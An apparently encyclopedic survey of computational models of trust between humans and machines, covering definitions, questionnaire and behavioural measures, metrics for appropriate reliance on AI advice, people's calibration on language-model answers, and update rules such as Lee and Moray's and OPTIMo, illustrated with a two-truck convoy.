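# Computational models of trust and autonomy between humans and machines

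## What is being estimated, and by whom

Computational models of trust quantify how far one party expects another to do what is needed when the outcome is uncertain. Researchers build models to measure or predict a person's judgement of how far to rely on a machine. A machine can also compute how far to rely on a person. Engineers want these estimates to decide how much each party may do alone and how closely each needs to watch the other. The work takes most of its concepts from psychology and sociology and much of its mathematics from probability theory. Its usual subjects are robots, vehicles and industrial control.

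In a convoy of two trucks, a driver steers the first, and the second follows under automatic control with nobody in the cab. The driver relies on the follower to keep its distance and brake in time. The follower relies on the driver to choose a safe speed and route, because its software copies both. Researchers call the party that relies on another the trustor, and the other party the trustee. Here the driver and the follower each have both roles, and there are five quantities to estimate.

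| Quantity | In the convoy | How anyone can learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Human trust | The driver's own expectation that the follower will brake in time | Indirectly, from what the driver reports or does |
| Trust estimate | The follower's computed guess at that expectation | From the software |
| The machine's trustworthiness | How dependably the follower does brake in time | From tests and service records |
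| The person's trustworthiness | How skilfully, attentively and honestly the driver in fact leads | From the driving; motives stay hidden |
| Artificial trust | The follower's computed estimate of how far it can rely on the driver for this task | From the software |

The two computed numbers do not mean that the truck feels anything. The other three quantities exist whether or not anyone has measured them, so checking a computed number requires a ground truth, an independent measurement to compare it with. One estimate can be wrong while the other is right. For example, the software might rate the driver's skill correctly but misread frequent glances in the mirror as distrust when they are only a good habit.

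### Trust, reliance and autonomy

Reliance is the observable act of letting the other party decide or act. It usually follows trust, but under time pressure people can rely on a party they don't trust. A driver with two seconds to respond to the follower's warning of a blocked road would brake without checking, even with a low opinion of the warning system. Centeio Jorge, van Zoelen and colleagues (2024), in *Appropriate context-dependent artificial trust in human-machine teamwork*, suggest a similar case from rescue work, where someone may leave an urgent job such as carrying a victim to a teammate they would not choose if there were more time. A lack of alternatives can also produce cooperation without trust, as Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) observed of people at work in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*.

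Haste can also keep people from relying on a machine they trust. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), describe operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. A researcher could not tell from a log of who used the system that these operators trusted it, or that others who used it in haste did not.

Autonomy is the range of decisions a party may take without the other's approval. The follower has little if it must ask before widening the gap, and more if it may leave the lane without asking to avoid debris. The driver's autonomy also matters. *Toward Mutual Trust Modeling in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Alhaji, Rausch and Prilla, 2020) argues that a robot that tracks trust on both sides would free the person from constant monitoring, and counts this as a gain in human autonomy.

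Whether wider autonomy is wise depends on calibration, which is how closely trust matches trustworthiness. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a machine's capabilities overtrust and trust that falls short of them distrust, and they give examples of both. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. After the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills distrusted automated controllers and rejected them, losing much of the potential benefit.

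Trust can be about right on average and still be badly calibrated. Suppose the follower brakes in time 99 times out of 100 on dry roads and 90 times out of 100 on ice, and the driver expects 95 in both conditions. The driver is about right overall, but slightly too wary on dry roads and dangerously relaxed on ice. The driver's trust lacks specificity, Lee and See's term for matching trust to the particular function and moment.

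Deciding whether to rely on the machine takes more than good calibration, because it also depends on how well the person would do unaided. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) draws this comparison between machine and person from experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues. Misuse is relying on a machine that performs worse than the person, and disuse is refusing one that performs better.

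### Three definitions of trust

Researchers disagree about what sort of thing trust is, and each answer gives a modeller something different to measure.

Mayer and colleagues wrote about managers and employees. They define trust as a trustor's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something important to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control that party. Willingness is separate from action because the trustor takes the risk only if trust exceeds the perceived risk. Two drivers who trust the follower equally may therefore act differently if one sees more danger in fog. A modeller can measure the willingness itself, the perceived risk, the risk-taking behaviour, and the trustor's general propensity to trust, which operates before there is any evidence about the trustee. Mayer and colleagues recommend using a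 survey to measure willingness and actual conduct to measure risk-taking, with monitoring scored in reverse, so the driver's mirror glances would count as a refusal of risk. They concede that willingness is the hardest part of their model to measure.

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve ..." under uncertainty and vulnerability. They place it in a chain taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. A modeller can therefore ask operators to rate their trust, record their reliance separately, and study what comes between the two, such as workload or self-confidence. The modeller can also compare the ratings with the machine's capability to measure how well trust is calibrated.

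*A Unified Bi-directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues, 2021) adopts the definition of trust that best suits computation, from Kok and Soh (2020). It defines trust as a "multidimensional latent variable" that links past events to the trustor's later choice to rely on the trustee in an uncertain environment. A latent variable can't be observed directly, so a model infers it from what can be. Here the inputs are the trustee's successes and failures, the outputs are the trustor's choices, and trust is the hidden quantity that best connects them. A machine can update this estimate while it works, without interrupting anyone with a questionnaire. But if choices are the only evidence, the model will count the driver's haste after the two-second warning as trust.

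Two models may both be described as predicting "trust" when one predicts a survey answer and the other predicts the next button press. A model's success at predicting button presses is no evidence that it can predict survey answers.

### The grounds of trustworthiness

Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier lists of what makes people seem trustworthy, some with as many as ten items, and reduced them to three. Ability is the set of skills that gives a party influence in a particular domain. It does not carry over to other domains, so a good analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the trustee wants to do good to the trustor, apart from any selfish profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. In their example, a mentor with skill and integrity but no attachment to a junior colleague might use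 a mistake the colleague confided in them for the company's benefit, while a kind mentor who lacks ability might harm the colleague's career. The three can vary independently, and a shortage of any one can undermine trust.

The scheme needs changing for machines because automation has no intentions of its own. Lee and See replace ability with performance (what the automation does), integrity with process (how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation), and benevolence with purpose (why its designers built it, and whether the present use falls within that intent). The good will that a driver looks for in the follower belongs to the people who made it.

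The psychologists Malle and Ullman, who studied how ordinary people use words about trust, offer a simpler division. They separate performance trust, which concerns whether something is reliable and capable, from moral trust, which concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, uses their division to argue against rating machines on a single scale. The same highly lethal drone may be trustworthy to an army unit fighting a comparable enemy and deeply untrustworthy to peacekeepers. Any trustworthiness score therefore needs to specify the task it applies to.

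People do have intentions, so all three of Mayer's grounds remain relevant when the machine is the trustor. But the machine cannot observe a person's internal qualities directly and must infer them from observable cues. Centeio Jorge and colleagues call the qualities krypta and the cues manifesta. They expect the relevant qualities to vary with the work. Ability may be enough on an assembly line, while search and rescue can involve moral decisions that require integrity.

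### From Muir to artificial trust

The study of trust in automation grew out of research on trust between people. In the 1980s Bonnie Muir combined a sociologist's account of trust, Barber's, with a psychological account of close relationships by Rempel and colleagues, and applied the result to machines. In Abbass and colleagues' summary, Muir's formula is a sum of three expectations:

trust = expected persistence + expected competence + expected responsibility

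Persistence means that the natural and social order will continue. Competence is the trustee's technical performance, and responsibility is the trustee's duty to act properly where the trustor cannot check. Simply adding the three lets high competence make up for doubtful responsibility, which fits poorly with Mayer's later example of a mentor. Muir also suggested practical ways to calibrate trust, including training, explicit data about a machine's competence, and letting users decide which functions to hand over.

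All of this work concerned a person judging a machine. By 2013, the reverse was on the agenda of a spring symposium on trust and autonomous systems held by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Its cochairs, Sofge, Kruijff and Lawless, asked what algorithms or techniques would allow machines "to develop trust in a human operator". Progress was slow, and in 2020 Alhaji and colleagues still complained that most research neglected the mutual side of trust.

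As the second direction developed, researchers came to use "natural trust" in two ways. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues use it for the human's own trust and use "artificial trust" for the robot's. *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 101 papers, uses "artificial trust" in the same way but uses "natural trust" for the robot's estimate of how far another agent trusts it. In the convoy, "natural trust" could therefore mean either the driver's own trust or the follower's stored estimate of it. A reader who misses the difference could think that a person's trust had risen when only the robot's estimate had changed. Calling the first "human trust" and the second "trust estimate" avoids the confusion.

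### Probability as a degree of belief

Many of these models express trust as a probability, a degree of belief between 0 (certainty that something is false) and 1 (certainty that it is true). A value of 0.5 means the evidence favours neither side. Updating the belief means shifting it towards whichever explanation made the new evidence more likely.

Suppose the follower's software classes every driver as either alert or drowsy. An alert driver brakes smoothly 9 times in 10, and a drowsy one 5 times in 10. With no history, the software assigns each type a probability of 0.5. Then the driver brakes harshly. A drowsy driver does that five times as often as an alert one, so the probability that this driver is alert drops to about 0.17. Each later smooth stop favours alertness by only 9 to 5, so it takes three to bring the probability back above 0.5. One harsh stop outweighs two smooth ones here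 because alert drivers rarely brake harshly.

The software's belief about the driver is distinct from its forecast for the next stop, which averages the chance of smooth braking across the two kinds of driver, weighting each by the current degree of belief in it. The forecast starts at 0.7 and falls to about 0.57 after the harsh stop. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues define trust as a forecast, the probability that the trustee will succeed at a given task, averaged over what the trustor believes about the trustee's capabilities. Their trustor starts by treating every level of capability as equally likely and revises that belief as it observes successes and failures.

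Mayer and colleagues had described the same loop without numbers. The outcome of each risk changes how the trustor sees the trustee's ability, benevolence and integrity, which affects trust the next time. In their model, the trustor's propensity to trust corresponds to the starting belief. The software's forecasts can also be checked against outcomes. When it gives a 0.7 probability of smooth braking, the braking should be smooth about seven times in ten.

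### Whether a machine can trust at all

It is debatable whether 0.57 measures trust or is only a reliability score, and the way artificial trust is constructed gives some support to the second view. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues start with their model of a human trustor and set its parameters to remove subjective bias, which leaves a robot they describe as "infinitely pragmatic". The result is the probability that a person's capabilities meet a task's requirements.

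Abbass and colleagues set a stricter condition for trust. They hold that an agent cannot trust unless it has the free will to act autonomously, and that a person who relies on a machine with no understanding of trust has only confidence in its performance. If such a machine fails, they say, people blame the manufacturer. They offer this view as a guiding principle and accept that other researchers set different conditions for trust.

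In *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) raise the objection from social science that trust between people is a mutual commitment, which changes what each may do and may demand of the other. Such trust requires the possibility of betrayal, which, unlike mere disappointment, involves self-interest and an intention to harm. It also requires the trustor to submit to the trustee's judgement, whereas someone who merely relies on another remains the judge. They say that a robot can disappoint its user but cannot betray anyone, and that nobody can sensibly demand that it treat them as they deserve. *The Development of Overtrust* similarly argues that people who know they are trusted feel bound not to let the trustor down, and that an artefact does not.

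Defenders of the wider usage reply that trust does not have to be mutual. They draw on the one-directional model of Mayer and colleagues, in which a trustor can trust someone who does not trust them back. Wacquez and colleagues answer that if the trustee's point of view is irrelevant, the right word is reliance. They do allow for a compromise based on a broader idea of trust as an unreflective, practical way of engaging with the world, including machines.

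Lee and See report an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could delegate control of a pump, either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The same controller ran the pump in both conditions. Delegation to the supposed human depended partly on how trustworthy participants thought they appeared to others, whereas delegation to the automation did not, and it followed participants' trust more closely. The mutual awareness that Wacquez and colleagues describe therefore affects behaviour, but it seems to be absent when the partner is a machine. Trust in a machine is more limited than trust between people, but it still predicts what operators do, which is all that most modellers need.

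Wacquez and colleagues have in mind a person who trusts a robot. Their objection is weaker when the person is the trustee, because a person can betray trust. A driver may hide exhaustion to finish a shift, knowing that the follower will copy every mistake. The follower still feels and promises nothing, and "trust" may be too strong a word for its estimate. But an estimate based on skill alone would predict poorly because it would leave out the driver's honesty.

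## Measuring a person's trust in a machine

Researchers cannot observe the convoy driver's trust in the follower directly, so they measure something that should vary with it. They can give the driver a questionnaire, log how often the driver overrides the follower, or use sensors to record where the driver looks and how quickly they react. A study would normally consider these methods in that order, because a questionnaire needs no equipment and sensor measurements need a lot.

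### Questionnaires

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. The most popular questionnaire comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a US Air Force report whose journal version followed in 2000. Respondents rate twelve statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive".

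The scale is popular despite weaknesses in how it was developed. Jian and colleagues tested single words that people associate with trust, grouped them statistically, and wrote statements based on the groups. Expert reviewers for George Mason University's database of human-robot interaction scales note that the developers did not report how they turned words into statements. The reviewers could not tell whether anyone had tested the statements before the scale was used.

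Jian and colleagues also concluded that trust and distrust were opposite ends of one scale, because people who scored high on one tended to score low on the other. Scharowski and colleagues tested this with 1,485 people, who watched both trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems at work and rated them. A model with a single scale fitted the ratings poorly, and the fit became acceptable only when the researchers treated trust and distrust as separate quantities.

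This affects scoring, because many researchers reverse the five distrust ratings and average all twelve. Suppose one person finds a system both capable and worrying, and gives every statement a 6. Another has no opinion and gives every statement a 4. Their averages are almost the same, 4.3 and 4.0. Separate scores for trust and distrust would distinguish the two people. They would also show whether people actively distrust a bad system, as a designer should want them to.

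*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), a validation study led by the Australian research agency CSIRO, found the same two groups of answers but interpreted them more cautiously. People may simply respond differently to negatively worded statements, in which case the second quantity comes from the wording. The study still judged the full scale fit for use. Participants read about a self-driving car, a shopping assistant or a medical app that worked either well or badly, and trust scores differed between the two versions by 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations, a very large effect. Trust scores also predicted whether people said they would use the system. Trust in the AI usually correlated with a tendency to trust machines, but mostly not with a general tendency to trust other people.

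These results show that ratings on the scale change with what people read about a machine. Nobody in the study used one of the systems, so the results don't show whether the ratings predict what people do. The same survey collected the trust ratings and people's stated intentions, which probably makes the two correlate more strongly than they otherwise would.

Twelve statements are too many to answer every few minutes, so the CSIRO-led team also tested a version with three, which cover confidence in the assistant, its reliability and whether the respondent can trust it. Scores fell when the assistant lacked integrity, even though none of the three statements mentions it. The short version can thus detect a loss of trust without indicating the cause.

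Malle and Ullman's multidimensional scale is better at finding the cause. Respondents rate how well single words describe the machine, and the words are grouped under performance trust ("predictable", "skilled") and moral trust ("candid", "principled"). Respondents can also mark a word as not applicable, so someone who thinks a robot arm cannot be candid doesn't have to invent a rating. In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021) found that people do reject words. Many who read about a robot guiding a fire evacuation thought "principled" did not apply to it. A moral trust score for such a robot therefore comes only from people who think the moral words apply to it.

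Researchers often reword the scale they choose, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications do this and that few check the altered version. Even small changes can affect how people rate a technology, so scores from two studies that name the same scale may not be comparable.

### Interventions, acceptance and monitoring

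Researchers can record behaviour without stopping the work. When a person supervises a robot and can take over, researchers can count the interventions, but the count means little without a record of how well the robot was doing. A driver who overrides a self-driving vehicle may distrust it in general, or may have seen a deer that its sensors missed. *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette, 2020) describes OPTIMo, a model that addresses this problem by combining the supervisor's interventions with the robot's failures and task performance. OPTIMo updates its trust estimate as the work goes on.

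When a machine only gives advice, researchers count how often people accept it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes two common measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the machine's advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed their answer to match the advice. The agreement fraction is easier to collect but more misleading, since two good doctors will agree on most patients even if neither listens to the other.

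Whether people accept a machine also depends on the alternatives. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, asked 55 Colombian students whom they would consult in 30 situations, some factual and others emotional or moral. The students chose an adult 35% of the time and an AI chatbot 28%. Those who trusted the human advisers less were more likely to choose the AI. Some apparent trust in machines may therefore be distrust of the alternatives, at least when people say whom they would ask.

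The third behaviour to record is monitoring, which Mayer and colleagues treat as evidence against trust. Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, measure it automatically. They estimate a worker's line of sight from the angle of the head, then convert its distance from the robot's gripper into a score between 0 (ignoring the gripper) and 1 (watching it closely). The method cannot detect eye movements when the head is still, or show whether a worker is watching out of suspicion or habitual care.

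### Movement and bodily signals

Campagna and colleagues then tested whether such signals can predict what a person says about trust. Fourteen students and research staff worked with a robot arm that poured the contents of one beaker into another that the participant held. The contents were coarse salt, but the researchers described them as hazardous chemicals. The robot varied how quickly it moved, how far it kept from the participant's body and how high it poured. Each participant did the task 16 times and, after every round from the second on, said whether the latest movement or their previous favourite increased their trust more. This gave 210 comparisons.

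A computer model then predicted each choice from the participant's reaction time, gaze, head movement and hand speed, together with the smoothness and curvature of the robot's path. The best version was right 84% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. Reaction time and attention to the task mattered most. People who froze tended to prefer the earlier movement, while those who moved more tended to prefer the new one. Smoother robot movements did not reliably increase trust, perhaps because people found them slow.

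The 84% probably overstates how well the method would work with a new person. The researchers had only 210 examples, so they generated another 630 artificial ones and gave each the majority label of the five real examples most like it, which makes those labels easy to predict. They added the artificial examples to the data before the evaluation, and the paper describes no test on people whose data the model had never seen. Such a test matters because people differ. Across the group, paying less attention to the task usually went with a preference for the new movement, but for one participant, paying more attention did.

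The model also predicts which of two movements a person prefers, not how much the person trusts the robot. Someone could prefer the slower pour and still distrust the robot completely.

Other researchers use signals from the body. Rezaei Khavas and colleagues describe a system by Khalid and colleagues that combines facial expression, voice and heart rate with people's own reports, and sorts trust into three levels. Heart rate also rises with effort and excitement, so a system like this needs other evidence that the robot caused the rise.

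### When the measures disagree

People's trust ratings can stay almost the same when their behaviour changes, so a questionnaire alone can miss the change. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants judged each review alone, then saw an AI's verdict and could change their answer. Half of them also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the AI. The highlighting made people more likely to correct a wrong first answer when the AI was right, but the average trust rating was 4.40 out of 7 with highlighting and 4.45 without it.

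People who reported more trust in the AI accepted slightly more of its correct advice, but also slightly more of its wrong advice. In this experiment, trust ratings weakly predicted how willing a person was to follow the AI, but higher ratings did not indicate better judgment about when to follow it.

A disagreement between ratings and behaviour may point to haste, self-confidence or a lack of alternatives, and averaging the two into one "trust score" would discard that information. A researcher who wants to predict the next override should give more weight to past overrides, but one who wants to know whether people would keep the machine if they had a free choice has more reason to ask them.

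Bodily signals cannot show on their own how much a person trusts a machine, because researchers interpret them using the other measures. Campagna and colleagues trained their model on stated preferences, so if participants misreported their trust, the model learned to reproduce their errors.

### Whether people rely on the right advice

Even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether a person relies on the machine at the right times. Researchers use "appropriate reliance" to mean following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure this and found little agreement on how to do it. Ten of the experiments looked only at whether people's final decisions followed correct advice and rejected incorrect advice. This method counts people as relying appropriately on the machine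 even when they already had the right answer.

Schemmer and colleagues avoid this by recording the person's first answer and leaving out every case where it matches the machine's. They then calculate two ratios:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = times the person switched to correct advice ÷ times the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = times the person kept a correct answer ÷ times the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

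Both measures run from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal. Suppose two people each disagree with an AI on 60 reviews. The AI is right on 40 of them, and the person is right on the other 20.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the AI was right | 30 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Held firm when the AI was wrong | 8 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.40 | 0.90 |
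| Accepted the AI's answer | 42 of 60 (70%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Right in the end | 38 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

Both people accept the AI's answer 70% of the time, so the switch fraction doesn't distinguish them. The agreement fraction is even less informative because it also counts reviews where the person agreed with the AI from the start. If each person had another 140 such reviews, both would have an agreement fraction of 91%.

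Person A would have done better by always following the AI, which would have given 40 right answers instead of 38. Schemmer and colleagues derive a general rule that a person improves on the AI only if the errors they catch outnumber the pieces of correct advice they reject. Person A catches 0.40 × 20 = 8 errors but rejects 0.25 × 40 = 10 pieces of correct advice.

In the hotel review experiment, relative AI reliance was 0.30 without highlighting and 0.39 with it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance changed little, from 0.72 to 0.69. Participants erred mainly by keeping their own wrong answers, which they did in most cases where the AI offered the right one.

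Asking participants for a first answer may have caused some of this stubbornness, because people who have committed to an answer are slower to give it up. Schemmer and colleagues accept that this could have lowered relative AI reliance. Asking for a first answer also changes the task, since a driver with two seconds to respond to the follower's warning has no time to write down what they would have done without it. Another limitation is that 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, often on tasks with little connection to their own work.

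### Following too often and following at the wrong times

A person can have a low ratio without having made a mistake, because some wrong advice looks exactly like good advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and uses it as well as possible. They also object that the usual definition treats all errors alike, even though wrongly following the AI does little harm, on average, when the person's own answer was no more likely to be right.

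Their method needs four scores, each an average payoff:

- the baseline, which is the better of always following the AI and always following the person's own first answer;
- the benchmark, which is what the ideal decision-maker would score by choosing between the two answers case by case;
- the constrained benchmark, which is what the ideal decision-maker would score if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did;
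- the real person's score.

The gap between the benchmark and the baseline is the most that anyone could gain by combining the two sets of answers. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − real score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

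For Person A, the baseline is 40 right answers. If the reviews contain enough clues to settle every case, the benchmark is 60. Person A followed the AI 42 times, and the best possible score with 42 acceptances is 58, because at least two of those acceptances must be wrong. Reliance loss is therefore (60 − 58) ÷ 20 = 0.10, and discrimination loss is (58 − 38) ÷ 20 = 1.00. Person A follows the AI about as often as they should, but in the wrong cases, so urging them to trust it less would barely help. Person B has the same reliance loss and no discrimination loss.

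Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. Bansal's team suspected that explanations had not helped because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo's team found that people did follow it slightly too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Explanations that show where the AI tends to fail would therefore be more useful than attempts to raise or lower trust overall.

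The method can also expose a badly designed experiment. In a hotel review study by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that always following it would have beaten the average result in every condition. Lai and Tan had ranked the conditions partly by how often people accepted the advice, which they took as a measure of trust. But combining human and AI judgment offered almost no gain, so the study was a weak test of whether people can do it well.

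The benchmark is the weak point. Guo and colleagues estimate it mainly by assuming, as in the example above, that the evidence in each case determines which answer is better. Real reviews are more ambiguous, so this assumption overstates both the ideal decision-maker's performance and the losses. They repeated the analysis with a more conservative estimate and reached the same conclusions.

### Trust in language models

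Language models make it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones, because they can explain both equally fluently. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how well people make this distinction. In the main experiments, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, with the model's explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model had computed for its answer, which users normally don't see.

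They used two metrics, which roughly match the two kinds of loss. Expected calibration error groups answers by the confidence people expressed and averages the gap between that confidence and the share of answers that were right. If someone says 90% for 20 answers and gets 12 right, then says 50% for another 20 and gets 10 right, the gaps are 30 points and zero, so the error is 15 points. The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

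| Model and task | AUC of the model's own probabilities | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities contained a useful signal about which answers were wrong, but very little of it reached the reader. People were also badly overconfident on the multiple-choice questions, partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many that were difficult for the models. The models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and participants had no way of knowing this. The choice of questions does less to explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because a person can do this well even on a set of difficult questions.

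Longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [B]", a difference too small to show that either was better.

People may also misjudge language models because they reason about them as they would about other people. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, an account of research by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, gives the example of a friend who is fussy about grammar. Most of us would assume that the friend also writes good sentences. The researchers argue that people make the same kind of inference about language models, even though a model that does one task well may do a related one badly. A user who has seen a model answer a hard question correctly may trust it on an easier one that it gets wrong.

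The three models in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments are now old, and their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. A more accurate model would reduce overconfidence even if its users learned nothing, because their high estimates would more often be right. It would not necessarily improve discrimination, and its remaining mistakes might be harder to spot.

Steyvers and colleagues narrowed both gaps by having the models produce explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and keeping only the responses where the phrase matched the model's computed probability. People's estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong. However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge the questions required, so even when they realised that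 the model was probably wrong, they had no better answer to give.

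## Predicting how a person's trust changes with experience

A questionnaire or a log of overrides describes a person's trust up to the moment of measurement. To plan ahead, the convoy's software would also need to predict how far the driver's trust will fall after a late stop and how many good stops will restore it. Researchers do this with an update rule, a formula that calculates a person's expected trust after an event from their trust before it and what the machine just did. The rules differ in which other factors they include, such as the person's reactions, the length of their experience and the task.

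### Lee and Moray's time-series model

Lee and Moray published an early rule of this kind in 1992. It predicts trust from the previous level of trust, the system's performance and any faults. Wang, Humphrey and colleagues (2017), in *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop*, use a rule of the same general form. Without the terms they add for the person's own performance, it is:

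trust now = A × trust before + B₁ × performance now − B₂ × performance before − D₁ × fault now + D₂ × fault before

The letters are weights that researchers estimate from recorded trust ratings. Suppose A is 0.8, B₁ is 0.2, D₁ is 0.3 and the other two weights are zero. If performance stays at 0.9, trust settles at 0.90. A single fault then lowers it to 0.60, and it recovers to 0.66, 0.71 and 0.75 over the next three trials. Each trial closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so one fault lowers trust for some time. B₂ and D₂ account for people who respond to changes in performance as well as its level.

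*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, which people could run by hand or with three automatic controllers. In the first, a fault affected trust over several trials. In the second, a time-series model based on trust, self-confidence and a fixed bias for each operator explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the controllers. The third gave similar results with different faults, and the operators' biases matched their general attitudes to automation.

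Those percentages show how well trust ratings explain the use of automation, not how well faults predict trust ratings. A designer who wants to predict an operator's next choice from the machine's faults has to predict trust from the faults and then the choice from trust, and errors in the first prediction carry over into the second.

Researchers still use linear rules, partly because they are easy to interpret. Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, fitted one to data from people who supervised an object-collecting robot while also tracking a target. Their model includes the supervisor's engagement as well as trust, because a busy person may leave the robot alone for reasons unrelated to trust.

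A linear rule has two drawbacks. A fault lowers trust by the same amount whether it is the first or the hundredth, and a run of faults can push the predicted trust below zero. Lee and Moray's rule also doesn't use the person's reactions. Its trust estimate would be the same even if the convoy driver grabbed the controls after every stop.

### OPTIMo: trust as a hidden state

OPTIMo, mentioned earlier for its use of interventions, does take those reactions into account. Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek published it in 2015. It predicts a person's hidden level of trust from the robot's performance, then corrects the prediction with evidence from the supervisor. Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, gives the details of a version that updates every three seconds. The prediction step is:

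expected trust = trust before + bias + W₁ × performance now + W₂ × change in performance

Performance runs from 0, when the robot's software is failing, to 1. Each supervisor has their own bias and weights. One supervisor had a fitted bias of −0.0089 and weights of 0.0153 and 0.0029, so three seconds of good performance raised trust by 0.0064. The first three seconds of a failure lowered it by 0.0118, and every further three seconds lowered it by 0.0089. This supervisor's trust took two good three-second intervals to recover from one bad one.

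OPTIMo assigns a probability to each of 300 levels of trust between 0 and 1. These probabilities start equal, because people told Xu that they found it hard to rate a robot before working with it. To correct each prediction, OPTIMo raises the probability of the levels that best explain what the supervisor did. For the supervisor above, the fitted chance of intervening was 99.6% when trust was steady at 0.8, and less than 0.01% when it was steady at 0.9. If those two levels were equally probable beforehand, a single intervention would shift almost all of their probability to 0.8. The threshold may be this sharp partly because Xu had little data for each person.

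In Xu's task, supervisors also took over to point the robot at a new target, and OPTIMo receives a separate signal when this happens. When the signal is on, the model predicts an intervention even from a supervisor who fully trusts the robot, so taking over no longer counts as evidence of distrust. This works only when the software can detect the reason for taking over, so it would not help with the deer that a vehicle's sensors missed.

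OPTIMo can also use reports from supervisors, who press a button to show whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same, and occasionally rate it on a scale.

Xu tested the model on 21 robotics researchers from seven Canadian universities. They supervised a simulated drone as it followed roads, forest paths and coastlines in satellite images, and they could take over the steering at any time. Each person rated their trust after each of ten short sessions. Xu fitted the models to the first five sessions and used them to predict the ratings in the last five. The errors below are root mean square errors on a trust scale from 0 to 1. This measure is the square root of the average squared gap between prediction and rating, so large misses count for more.

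| Model | Evidence about the robot | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| OPTIMo, updated once per session | Its own failures | 0.12 |
| OPTIMo, updated every three seconds | Its own failures | 0.16 |
| Lee and Moray's rule, fitted to each person | Its own failures | 0.32 |
| Lee and Moray's rule, fitted to each person | Failures and an outside measure of performance | 0.27 |
| Lee and Moray's rule, fitted to everyone together | Failures and an outside measure of performance | 0.14 |

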